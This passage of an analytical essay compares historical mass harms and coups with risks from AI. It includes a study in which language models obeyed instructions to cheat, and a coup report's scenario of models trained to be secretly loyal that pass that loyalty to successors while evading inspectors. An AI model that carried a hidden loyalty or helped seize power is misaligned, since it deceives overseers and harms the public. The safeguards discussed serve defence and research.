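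Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war in June 1980, because people had judged correctly when the equipment failed. Brown told Carter privately that he considered the situation "very serious" and worried that repeated false alarms might lead officers to ignore a real one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, doubts that the safeguards were as good as officials believed. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night, or if there had been a crisis, the same error might have led commanders to launch the bombers.

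These incidents weaken the case for expecting only misuse, and a count of completed disasters leaves them out. The industrial accidents that happened killed far fewer people than the genocides, but a nuclear war started by a faulty chip would have been the deadliest event of the era, and nobody would have intended it. How close any of the three alarms came to causing such a war is a matter of judgement.

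### Perimeter

In the 1970s, Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. Their solution was Perimeter, or the "dead hand", which gave part of the launch decision to a mechanism. Blair reconstructed the system in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

In a crisis, the General Staff sends a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocks the missiles. Instruments then monitor for nuclear explosions in the area and a loss of contact with the General Staff. If both occur, the system assembles a launch order and transmits it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. The rockets spend about half an hour crossing the missile fields, broadcasting the command to fire, and the missiles can launch without any action by their crews. American intelligence tracked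 a test of the system on 13 November 1984 but did not at first understand what it was.

Accounts differ on how much the people in the bunker decided. Blair describes a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures" while automatic equipment did the rest. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, in an interview carried by KPBS (2009), said the system passed the power to launch to a junior officer, and the National Security Archive also describes a few people underground who could launch the rockets. In this second account, the sensors triggered the transfer of power, and the officer then decided whether to launch. In both accounts, senior commanders had to switch the system on first, and people had chosen the conditions and the targets long before.

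So Perimeter is consistent with the premise that industrial machines had no goals of their own. It applied a fixed rule, and it could not switch itself on or look for another way to start a war if the rule's conditions weren't met. But its builders had handed over a decision that they could not take back once they were dead. According to Blair, American practice was similar in effect but relied on people. Military commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with Washington and saw signs of nuclear explosions.

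Thompson believes that Perimeter made the world safer. Leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths could wait to find out whether a warning was real, which gave them back some of the time that missiles had taken away. RAND, an American research organisation, lists a false attack indication from the system as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war. Both views can be right, since Perimeter can make a panicked decision less likely and still add a new way for a war to start by accident. Nobody outside Russia has the data to tell which effect is larger.

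### Mukden, 1931

Governments can also lose control when they delegate power to people who have plans of their own. Japan stationed the Kwantung Army in Manchuria to guard a Japanese-owned railway. Two of its staff officers, Colonel Itagaki Seishirō and Lieutenant Colonel Ishiwara Kanji, wanted Japan to take the whole region, for its resources and as a base against the Soviet Union. The cabinet in Tokyo did not want a war with China. When rumours of a plot reached Tokyo, army leaders there sent a general, Tatekawa Yoshitsugu, to restrain the officers. Tatekawa reached Mukden, now Shenyang, on 18 September 1931, and Itagaki arranged for him to spend the evening at a restaurant.

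The bomb the plotters set off beside the track that night did so little damage that a train passed over the spot soon afterwards. Itagaki used the explosion as a pretext to order an attack on the nearby Chinese garrison without waiting for his commander, who approved it within hours. The next day the cabinet resolved to keep the fighting from spreading, but the Kwantung Army went on taking cities. On 21 September the commander of Japanese forces in Korea sent troops across the border without the emperor's required sanction. Ministers then approved the money for the expedition because they saw no way of calling it back. By March 1932 the army had set up a puppet state in Manchuria, and in 1938 Itagaki became minister of war.

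The government had entrusted soldiers to the plotters' army, and the plotters used them for a purpose it had rejected and deceived it about what they were doing. Some senior officers in Tokyo sympathised with the plotters, so the conflict was not simply between a garrison and the capital. Even so, anyone who looked only at the orders from Japan's rulers would have found no plan to conquer Manchuria that September.

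### Misuse, accident or structure

The categories of AI risk also fit disasters involving older machines, but an event can have more than one kind of cause. Whittlestone's *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats structure as a way of looking at a risk, so an accident or a case of misuse can also have structural causes. The table gives the closest category for each event and the main reason to doubt that choice.

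| Event | Closest fit | Reason to hesitate |
|---|---|---|
| The Holocaust and the Rwandan genocide | Misuse | None of any weight |
| German invasions of Poland and the Soviet Union | Misuse | None of any weight |
| Hiroshima | Misuse | Leaders accepted civilian deaths as part of an attack meant to end the war |
| Conquest of Manchuria | Misuse by army officers | The government had not chosen it |
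| Outbreak of the First World War | Structure | Some leaders knowingly ran the risk |
| False alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 | Accident | Tight budgets, hurried equipment and short missile flight times |
| Banqiao, Bhopal and Chernobyl | Accident | Negligence |
| Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 | None | Policy, fear and false reports combined |

The false alarms show that an accident can stem from earlier failings. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, an audit for the US Congress, blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers to the task. Bhopal is harder to call an accident. Nobody wanted the gas to escape, but the plant's managers had shut down the refrigeration that kept its most dangerous chemical cool, and other safety equipment was out of service on the night of the leak.

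An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, although its sensors had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that too much braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. One commenter on Whittlestone's post refused to call this simply an accident, since the engineers had put appearances ahead of safety. Another comment on the post uses a scale from the law that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident.

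That scale fits the difficult cases better than three categories do. Hiroshima belongs near the top, because leaders knew the attack would cause the deaths. Bethmann Hollweg was reckless, and the managers at Bhopal were at least negligent. The Chinese famine moves up the scale over time. Local officials risked punishment if they admitted to a poor harvest, so they reported huge ones, and the state took its share of grain based on the false figures. At first the leaders may not have known that people were starving. Later many of them knew and kept collecting grain.

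The second and third steps of the argument from human perpetrators are largely correct, because people took part in every event in the table and none of the machines had a goal. But those steps don't establish that AI's dangers will be misuse and power concentration. The First World War and the Chinese famine together killed tens of millions of people, and neither resulted from a plan to kill on that scale. If the industrial record is a guide to AI, we should also expect accidents, and competition that pushes well-meaning companies and governments into dangerous choices, perhaps even into a loss of human influence that nobody plans.

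## How much did mass killing depend on willing people, and do machines refuse less?

The weapons of the industrial era needed people to operate them, so a leader who ordered a massacre depended on others to carry it out. At a 1996 symposium, the political scientist Daniel Goldhagen estimated that more than 100,000 Germans took part in the Holocaust (*The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate*, Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996). If enough of them had refused, the killing would have been slower or smaller. A leader with obedient machines would not need people's consent. If reluctance held back past perpetrators, then the industrial record understates how much harm people could do with AI.

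### The offer at Józefów

Some of the best evidence on refusal comes from Reserve Police Battalion 101, a unit of about 500 men from Hamburg that served in occupied Poland. Investigators questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. In *One Day in Jozefow* (1991), the historian Christopher Browning used the transcripts to reconstruct the battalion's first massacre. Most of the men were dockers, lorry drivers and other workers whom the army considered too old for the front. Their average age was 39, and about a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party.

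At dawn on 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, gathered them in the village of Józefów, where about 1,800 Jews lived. He was close to tears. He told them to pick out the young men for a labour camp and to shoot everyone else, about 1,500 women, children and old people. Then he offered to excuse any of the older men under him who did not feel up to it. One man stepped forward, and his captain began to berate him. Trapp silenced the captain, and ten or twelve others stepped out too. A lieutenant had asked for and been given a different assignment the day before.

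That makes at most 14 men out of roughly 500, or under 3 per cent, though they had only moments to decide, in front of their comrades. More dropped out during the day. Some asked a sergeant for guard duty, some kept busy around the trucks, and others began shooting but could not go on. Officers excused most of those who asked. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992, excerpted in The Montréal Review in 2024) estimates that perhaps 10 per cent of the battalion, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, never became killers.

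Those who held back faced mild consequences. The lieutenant said he would take no part in further actions against Jews without an explicit order, and Trapp protected him. His superiors later recalled him to Hamburg and promoted him. Another man got extra guard duty and no promotion, and one officer spitefully put a man in a firing squad because the man had not yet shot anyone. But Browning reports that in hundreds of post-war trials, no defendant could document a case of severe punishment for refusing to kill unarmed civilians.

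In the following months the battalion mostly emptied ghettos and forced people onto trains to Treblinka. SS auxiliaries recruited from Soviet prisoners of war usually did the most brutal work. Policemen who were still horrified by Józefów decades later spoke of the deportations with detachment, saying that they had only stood in the cordon. Men who had refused to shoot could usually stay out of the later hunts for Jews in the forests, because the officers preferred to take others. The battalion still killed the people it was ordered to kill, and Browning concludes that Trapp's offer "did not matter".

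### Why most of the men took part

Browning's explanation relies heavily on pressures found in most organisations. A man who stepped out left an unpleasant job to his comrades and looked like a coward, and a career policeman also had to consider his chances of promotion. Some who refused said they had businesses or trades to go back to. Refusers tended to say that they were too weak for the work. According to Illinois State University's account of a talk by Browning, this let them avoid the shooting without criticising the regime or their comrades.

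Goldhagen, in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), rejects this. He argues that most Germans grew up believing that Jews were a mortal danger to the country, so the policemen thought the killing was right and had little reluctance to overcome. At the symposium he pointed to their zeal. One member of the battalion testified that so many men volunteered for firing squads that some had to stay behind, and others ordered prints of photographs taken during the killings. Goldhagen also described a death march from the Helmbrechts camp in the last weeks of the war. One of Himmler's adjutants ordered the guards to stop killing Jews, but they went on to kill 275 of the 580 Jewish women. They killed none of the roughly 600 other prisoners.

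Goldhagen and Browning had read many of the same interrogations, but Goldhagen thought Browning too ready to believe killers who claimed to have been reluctant. In reply, Browning cited Oswald Rufeisen, who had no reason to flatter the killers. Rufeisen was a Jew passing as a Pole who worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in the Belorussian town of Mir. He recalled that three of its thirteen Germans never joined the expeditions against Jews, and that nobody bothered them about it. Browning also noted that 14 young men from Luxembourg, who had not grown up with German antisemitism, served in Battalion 101. The one German witness who described their role in detail said they took part in every action after Józefów. After hearing that a Pole had shot a German policeman, members of the battalion killed a dozen or more elderly villagers, mostly women, and then went to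 the cinema.

This dispute affects how much obedient machines would change. If Goldhagen is right, a leader whose people did not already hate the intended victims would have struggled to find enough killers, and machines would remove a serious obstacle. If Browning is right, ordinary social pressure can produce killers in many societies, so the obstacle was never very large. Browning cites the attack on the Polish villagers and the German army's massacres of Italian prisoners and Greek civilians, which support his view. But neither historian thinks the killers acted because they feared punishment.

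### From rifles to gas

Even shooters who did not refuse could break down, and the SS worked hard to keep them able to shoot. Russell (2019), in *Understanding Willing Participants, Volume 2*, traces this effort and compares it with the obedience experiments that the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran at Yale in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest shock. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer only helped, 37 of 40 did.

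After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, the massacres began with shootings at a distance. At Gargždai in Lithuania, a squad fired from 20 metres, with two men aiming at each victim. Distance made the killing easier for the shooters to bear but their shots less accurate, and in some massacres they buried wounded people alive. Moving closer improved their aim but increased the strain, which commanders tried to ease by making the victims face away, rotating the squads and handing out alcohol. Friedrich Jeckeln, a senior SS commander, divided the work into stages, so that some men took the victims' belongings, others made them lie down and others fired. At Babi Yar, a ravine in Kiev, forces under his direction shot 33,771 Jews in two days in September 1941, with the shooters working in one-hour shifts.

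According to Russell, an army psychiatrist who treated men from the squads thought the shootings had caused psychological disorders in about 20 per cent of them. On 15 August 1941, Himmler watched a unit under Arthur Nebe shoot 100 Jews at Minsk, the Holocaust Historical Society reports. By Jeckeln's account, Himmler told him on 4 December that shooting was too complicated and affected people badly, and that gas vans would be better. On 12 December, Himmler issued a secret order, quoted by the Jewish Virtual Library, that made it the "holy duty" of commanders to protect their men from emotional damage. August Becker, a chemist who worked on the vans, later testified that his superior had told him the firing squads could no longer bear the stress.

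Another solution was to have other people do the shooting. The Germans had 33,000 Eastern European auxiliaries at the end of 1941 and 300,000 by January 1943. In Lithuania, one SS unit reported more than 130,000 killings in under five months, and its commander claimed that only eight to ten reliable Germans had carried them out with Lithuanian helpers. Russell doubts that the auxiliaries found the work much easier. Many were drunk while they killed, and some had volunteered to escape starvation in prisoner-of-war camps.

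The gas van was a lorry with a sealed compartment into which its engine pumped exhaust fumes. It could kill between 25 and 60 people at a time without anyone having to shoot them, but the men outside could hear the victims, and someone had to remove the bodies. Yad Vashem's *Gas Vans* reports that the men who did this suffered mental stress, that the vans often broke down on bad roads, and that they could not kill as many people as the Nazis intended. Some units that had used the vans went back to shooting.

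Fixed gas chambers largely solved these problems for the organisers. The SS already had people who knew how to run them, because a programme to murder disabled people in Germany had used gas since 1940. At the death camps, guards forced Jewish prisoners to remove the bodies. Russell argues that Nazis called a killing method "humane" if the victims did not know they were about to die, death was instantaneous and left no visible wounds, and the killers did not have to touch, see or hear the victims. The gas chambers did not meet all these conditions, but they kept most of the staff away from the dying.

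They also needed few people. According to the journalist Gitta Sereny, whom Browning cites, 96 staff moved from the programme that killed disabled people to the death camps in Poland. Browning adds that auxiliaries outnumbered Germans by about four to one at the Operation Reinhard camps. Together, these figures suggest that roughly 500 people staffed three camps where the SS murdered well over a million people. This estimate leaves out the thousands who emptied the ghettos and guarded the trains, so gas reduced the number of killers much more than the number of participants.

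Concern for the shooters was only one reason for the change; Yad Vashem also mentions speed and secrecy. Much of the testimony about strain comes from defendants, who had an interest in seeming reluctant. Himmler's December order is stronger evidence, since he wrote it during the killing and for his own officers. Shooting also never stopped, and Russell attributes about a quarter of all Jewish deaths in the Holocaust to it.

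### What reluctance cost the organisers

Reluctance made the killing harder to organise. It took up officers' time and slowed some massacres. At Józefów, the officers worried by mid-morning that they would not finish by nightfall, and they had to send more men to the forest. But reluctance did not stop the killing, and it led the SS to develop methods that made it possible to kill more people.

The murder of psychiatric patients illustrates both lessons. In 1941 the army asked Walter Stahlecker's unit, which had already shot 748 patients in Lithuania, to shoot those at another hospital. Russell writes that shooters found these massacres especially distressing because patients often panicked and would not follow instructions. Stahlecker refused and told Himmler that the army should do its own dirty work. That October, when the army wanted three psychiatric hospitals near Novgorod to house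 its troops, Himmler decided to fly in a specialist team with gas vans.

Simple arithmetic helps to explain why so many refusals had so little effect. If a share r of the people whom an organiser approaches will refuse, then filling n places takes about

n / (1 − r)

requests. With 20 per cent refusing, the organiser needs to ask 125 people to find 100. Even if half refuse, asking 200 is enough. Refusal has a larger effect when the person is hard to replace or when others follow. Hitler officially halted the gassing of disabled Germans in August 1941 after public protests, most famously by Bishop Clemens August von Galen, although the killing continued less openly. The protesters included people whose support he wanted during a war.

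Replacing the men at Józefów with machines would therefore have saved the organisers trouble, but it probably would not have changed whether the massacre took place. Machines would matter more where a leader depends on people who are hard to replace, such as the soldiers and officials who can make a coup fail.

### Dice, taxes and delegation

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) compared how people and AI systems respond to dishonest orders, and also studied the people who give those orders. It included 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the same title.

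In the first task, participants saw ten dice rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on. Someone who reported a six every time would earn 60 cents, while the true rolls were worth 35. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others delegated the reporting to a simple computer program in one of three ways.

| Method of reporting | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
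|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll in person | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples | About 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

These figures come from an experiment with 597 people. A second experiment with 801 people, in which delegation was optional, gave much the same results. About half of those offered a program chose to use it. Köbis and colleagues think the dial and the training data made cheating easier because participants never had to say what they wanted the program to do. The 15 per cent figure needs care because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as cheating. Between a third and a half of the people who used the dial cheated to the maximum.

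In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in plain English, some for a human agent and some for a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. About a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and people did not ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents and paid them a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. When the instructions called for full cheating, 42 per cent of the human agents obeyed, compared with 93 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4. In a further test with three more models, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each obeyed 98 per cent of such instructions, and Meta's Llama 3.3 obeyed 79 per cent.

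The second task was closer to everyday life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended machine agents to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and human agents 85.0 per cent. When told to declare nothing, 26 per cent of human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 61 per cent of the time.

The gap on the tax task is smaller than those two figures suggest. In the detailed results, 35 per cent of the human agents refused outright and declared the full income, as GPT-4 did in 35 per cent of cases. Most of the other people cheated less than they had been told to and declared part of the income, which GPT-4 rarely did. Some of the policemen at Józefów made a similar compromise when they stayed in the firing squad and deliberately missed.

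Köbis and colleagues also tested guardrails, short messages meant to keep a model honest. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another said that inaccurate reporting of the dice was dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting under any circumstances. The researchers placed each message either in the model's standing instructions or at the end of the user's request. In the dice game, any of the six combinations made GPT-4 mostly honest, but the three newer models still cheated in most cases unless the outright ban came at the end of the request. The ban in that position also worked best on the tax task, although milder messages there made every model except Llama mostly honest too. This remedy is awkward because someone would have to foresee each form of cheating and add the ban to the request of a user who wants to cheat.

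Developers have since replaced all four models, so these percentages do not measure how often current systems obey dishonest instructions. The oldest of the four was the easiest to correct, so the comparison gives no reason to assume that newer models refuse more. Four models are also too few to establish that newer ones refuse less.

### From cheating to killing

Cheating over dice is weak evidence about atrocity, because the most anyone could gain was 60 cents and a false report in the dice game hurt only the researchers who paid for it. AI developers also train their models to treat grave requests differently from trivial ones. GPT-4's obedience fell from 93 to 61 per cent when the task changed from dice to taxes, and the researchers suggest that the mention of tax cued familiar moral rules in the models. They also cite tests in which leading models had strong but imperfect safeguards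 against requests for hate speech or advice on crime. In other studies they cite, the same models produced misleading medical information and malicious code.

The human results are an equally poor guide to mass killing. Most people in the dice game would not cheat fully for a stranger, but at least 80 per cent of Trapp's police battalion became killers. The people in the game worked for strangers they had met online, with no comrades watching and no war going on. A model that refused murderous orders as rarely as the policemen did would obey at least four times out of five, so human behaviour in the worst cases is a low standard for machines.

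Machine refusals could be a stronger check than human ones in one respect. Trapp could replace an unwilling man with a willing one, but every copy of a model has the same training, so if the model reliably refuses an order, asking another copy will not help. However, a government can switch to a different model or retrain the one it has. Anyone can download and modify Llama 3.3, for example, and a state that built its own AI could leave out the safeguards that a company puts into a public chatbot.

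The experiments also leave out the strain of killing. Even the men who obeyed at Józefów drank heavily afterwards, and one fired his gun in his sleep. Himmler looked for other methods largely because of this strain, and less because of outright refusal. The researchers believe that machines do not bear a moral burden as people do. If they are right, the owner of a model that refused as often as Trapp's men would still not need to rotate shifts, supply alcohol or provide psychiatric wards.

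The experiments more closely resemble another part of the Holocaust. Browning describes officials who scheduled trains, compiled lists or confiscated property without seeing a victim. Each task was a small part of the whole and looked like ordinary office work. An AI agent given only one of these tasks might not refuse it, even if the same model would always refuse to help with a massacre. Safeguards that judge each request separately would miss the larger purpose, so a government that wanted to use AI for persecution would have good reason to divide the work this way.

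## Does the record predict that states and leaders will misuse AI to gain power?

Coups are a good test of how much a would-be ruler depends on other people, and there are many to study. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. It argues that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to take over a country, including an established democracy. If this is right, step 4a of the argument from human perpetrators, which predicts misuse and power concentration, applies even to countries whose own history gives little reason to worry.

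### Why a coup needs people

Whether a military coup succeeds depends largely on what soldiers expect each other to do. Davidson explained this in episode *46* of the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most will support whoever seems likely to win. The plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the generals are with them, and occupy a few important buildings to make the announcement believable. If nobody objects, the announcement comes true. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the other soldiers prefer the old government, because none of them knows how many others agree.

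Established democracies rarely have military coups because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Plotters who seize power still need the rest of society to cooperate. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back.

In an executive coup, an elected leader stays in office and gradually removes the limits on his power, for instance by filling the courts with supporters. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before it became authoritarian. He thinks today's democracies are more vulnerable to this than to military coups, even without AI. But such a leader needs judges, legislators and officials to cooperate, so he has to offer a justification they can accept.

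### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

AI could remove this dependence most directly if a leader replaced soldiers and officials with systems that obeyed only him. He would no longer have to worry about people refusing illegal orders, leaking them to a newspaper or going on strike. This would require AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, when Davidson and his co-authors published their report. The systems would have to outperform the best human experts in fields such as military planning, and control robots that could fully replace soldiers. The armed forces would also have to deploy those robots widely, though not everywhere, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize power.

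Someone would also have to make the machines obey one person. The three researchers expect public scrutiny to discourage this, but they think a leader could succeed in a crisis or by exploiting an unclear rule. In one of their scenarios, an army trains its robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which comes first when the two conflict. Davidson pointed out in the interview that current law might allow robots that simply follow the commander-in-chief.

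They propose training military AI to refuse illegal orders and dividing control of it so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of robots, or large operations could require several people's approval. More tentatively, they suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing at a country's own citizens and adding an off-switch that works independently of the AI.

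Training AI systems to follow the law does not settle whose interpretation they should follow when a president and a court disagree. If the systems follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, that person has too much power. If they defer to a committee, the committee could stage the coup. If they apply the text as it stands, who governs might depend on an unnoticed loophole. Forethought recommends testing the rules on as many strange cases as possible before anyone relies on them. This would expose bad rules but would not resolve who should have final authority to interpret them.

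AI that was secretly loyal to one leader would also remove the risk that a fellow conspirator talks. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced most of its researchers with AI. He could tell these systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, including any the army later buys. The models would behave normally until he ordered them to help him take power.

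This scenario assumes that AI does most AI research, with few people watching, and that inspectors can't find the loyalty. By April 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was basic, easy to discover and took a lot of technical work to produce. Davidson and his co-authors worry that a leading company may have much better AI than its inspectors, though they do not claim that hiding a loyalty will always be easier than detecting it. They want outside auditors to see a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it. They also want separate teams to control different stages of development, and several people to review every piece of code. They say a company could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that anyone could check later whether someone had altered the model. They also say armies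 should use AI from several independent developers, in case one of them has been compromised.

Exclusive access matters because rivals usually keep each other in check. Raising a private army has always taken many people and a long time, so a government would notice and stop it. A group with sole access to the most capable AI might design and build weapons in secret, hack the army's robots to take control of them, or out-plan its political opponents. This would require one project to have a long lead over the others and a few people inside it to control its best systems. The three researchers expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and they think self-improving AI could turn a small lead into a large one. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on one difficult science test.

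They recommend giving the most useful capabilities to the public where that is safe, and otherwise to several independent groups, such as auditors and legislators from all major parties. They also recommend that companies reveal what their internal models can do, and that governments avoid merging all advanced AI work into one national project unless other dangers require it.

These mechanisms can also strengthen each other. A chief executive with sole access to the best research systems could use them to give AI systems a hidden loyalty that nobody else had the tools to detect. The report calls the risk "alarmingly high", but its scenarios are hypothetical, and there are no completed cases from which to estimate a rate. The report does not assume that developers can align AI, since a leader might attempt a coup with systems that secretly had other aims.

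### Claude Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company considered it too dangerous to release to the public. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post from May 2026, argues that such a model reduces the number of people needed to cause serious disruption. In its scenario, a small group with early access looks for weaknesses in politically important computer systems and attacks those systems during a disputed election or succession crisis. The group then uses its contacts in the bureaucracy or security services to claim authority amid the confusion.

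According to the post, Mythos makes the early steps more plausible, up to the timing of the attack. But on Singh's account, the later steps decide whether a coup succeeds. Computer failures might make officers doubt that the government was still in control, but the plotters would have to convince them that someone else had taken over. A commenter adds that motivated people in their twenties can already break into important systems with ordinary tools, and that the security flaw itself is rarely the most important factor.

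The post is more persuasive about access. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. This is close to Forethought's recommendation that defenders of critical systems get hacking capabilities first. The arrangement also meant that one private company decided who could protect themselves. The post objects to the lack of agreed rules for this choice, not to Anthropic's conduct. It predicts that governments and political factions will pressure or infiltrate whichever company controls the most capable model.

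### Governments, insiders and lone attackers

The industrial record suggests worrying more about heads of state and generals than about lone criminals, because governments were behind the genocides and terrorists killed far fewer people. The coup report lists heads of state and generals as likely perpetrators, along with the leaders of AI companies. Company leaders fit this history less well, since arms manufacturers supplied the regimes behind the worst killings but did not overthrow those regimes.

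AI companies' safeguards mostly address misuse by customers rather than by states or leaders. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, tracks two forms of misuse, biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, as well as AI that improves itself. In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. These measures assume that the danger comes from a customer and that the company or a trusted institution should prevent it.

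Forethought notes that the rules for AI behaviour in 2025 were not designed with coups in mind. Employees could use versions of models with few safeguards, and a chief executive could demand a version with none and insist that nobody monitor how he used it. A filter on a public chatbot would not stop him. It would also miss much of what a ruler might ask for, since lobbying and legal research look the same whether or not the person asking is dismantling a democracy. The coup report therefore recommends that companies not only have models refuse individual requests but also keep records of use and review them over time, alongside the user's official duties.

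The companies still have a good reason to focus on lone attackers. Past terrorists, even Aum Shinrikyo with its trained chemists, killed few people partly because they lacked the skill to kill more. AI that supplied the missing expertise could remove that limit, and a disease, unlike Aum's nerve gas, can keep spreading after its release. The small death toll from past terrorism is therefore weak evidence about terrorists with advanced AI. The failure of many past coups is likewise weak evidence about coups with robot soldiers, because AI may remove what held back earlier plotters.

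The two dangers also call for somewhat different precautions. Keeping a dangerous capability secret protects the public from terrorists but gives insiders an advantage over everyone else. Publishing it reduces that advantage but helps terrorists. A safety policy based only on the risk from dangerous customers would therefore not account for the advantage secrecy gives insiders. As a compromise, the coup report proposes giving access to several trusted institutions that monitor one another. It calls access by a single group the worst arrangement.

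### AI in the Iran war

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, showed how quickly a government can make AI part of a war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reported that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify important targets and help choose weapons. Maven, built by the data company Palantir, combines intelligence in a program officers can use to plan strikes. Maven used Claude, but accounts of the model's role differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest.

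On that first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other estimates are somewhat higher. The school stood next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records still listed the site as belonging to the Guard.

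Just Security, a law and policy journal, writes that a preliminary military inquiry blamed this outdated entry. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but those planning the strike missed the note, and the military's computer systems did not share information properly. CNN's sources, however, said that officials had ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The warnings, which appeared in the platform used to develop targets, told them to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

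Sources disagree about how much AI contributed to these failures. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quotes sources who blame people. Bloomberg's later investigation, as EconoTimes describes it, gives the software a larger part. It found that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets and cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes, and that some officers trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered the attack, and the retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that reporting had not established that the Claude-powered part of Maven was involved in this strike. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its findings.

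On this evidence, the strike was an error, though possibly a reckless one. None of these accounts suggests that American officers knew they were aiming at a school full of children, or that Maven had an aim of its own. But the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, and the Asser Institute argues that those responsible neglected precautions so obviously that they could hardly deny having at least accepted the risk. If a court agreed, Minab would move up the scale from negligence towards intent.

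During the false alarm of November 1979, NORAD's officers checked the warning against their satellites and radars within a minute. At Minab, recent satellite photographs would have shown new walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor could not establish whether anyone had asked for a comparison. The planners could have used some of the hours Maven saved to make such checks.

The Pentagon had also cut back the staff whose job was to make such checks. A programme begun in 2022 called for officers to map where civilians were before an attack, but the government ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the school and linked their absence to staff cuts. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence,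 according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Verifying old records may suit AI better than finding new targets, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

The rest of the campaign is harder to classify. A deliberate strike on a missile base fits the broad definition of misuse, but many people would call it misuse only if they thought the war unjustified, and no fact about Maven can settle whether it was. The campaign is good evidence that governments will adopt AI for killing as soon as it is useful, as they did with railways and aircraft. But it does not show a leader using AI to gain power over his own country.

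### Who may limit the military's use of a model?

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is closer to the coup scenarios because it concerns who controls an army's AI. The company had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When the Pentagon later sought the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, Anthropic agreed except for mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened either to use emergency powers to declare Anthropic essential to national security or to label it a "supply chain risk", according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

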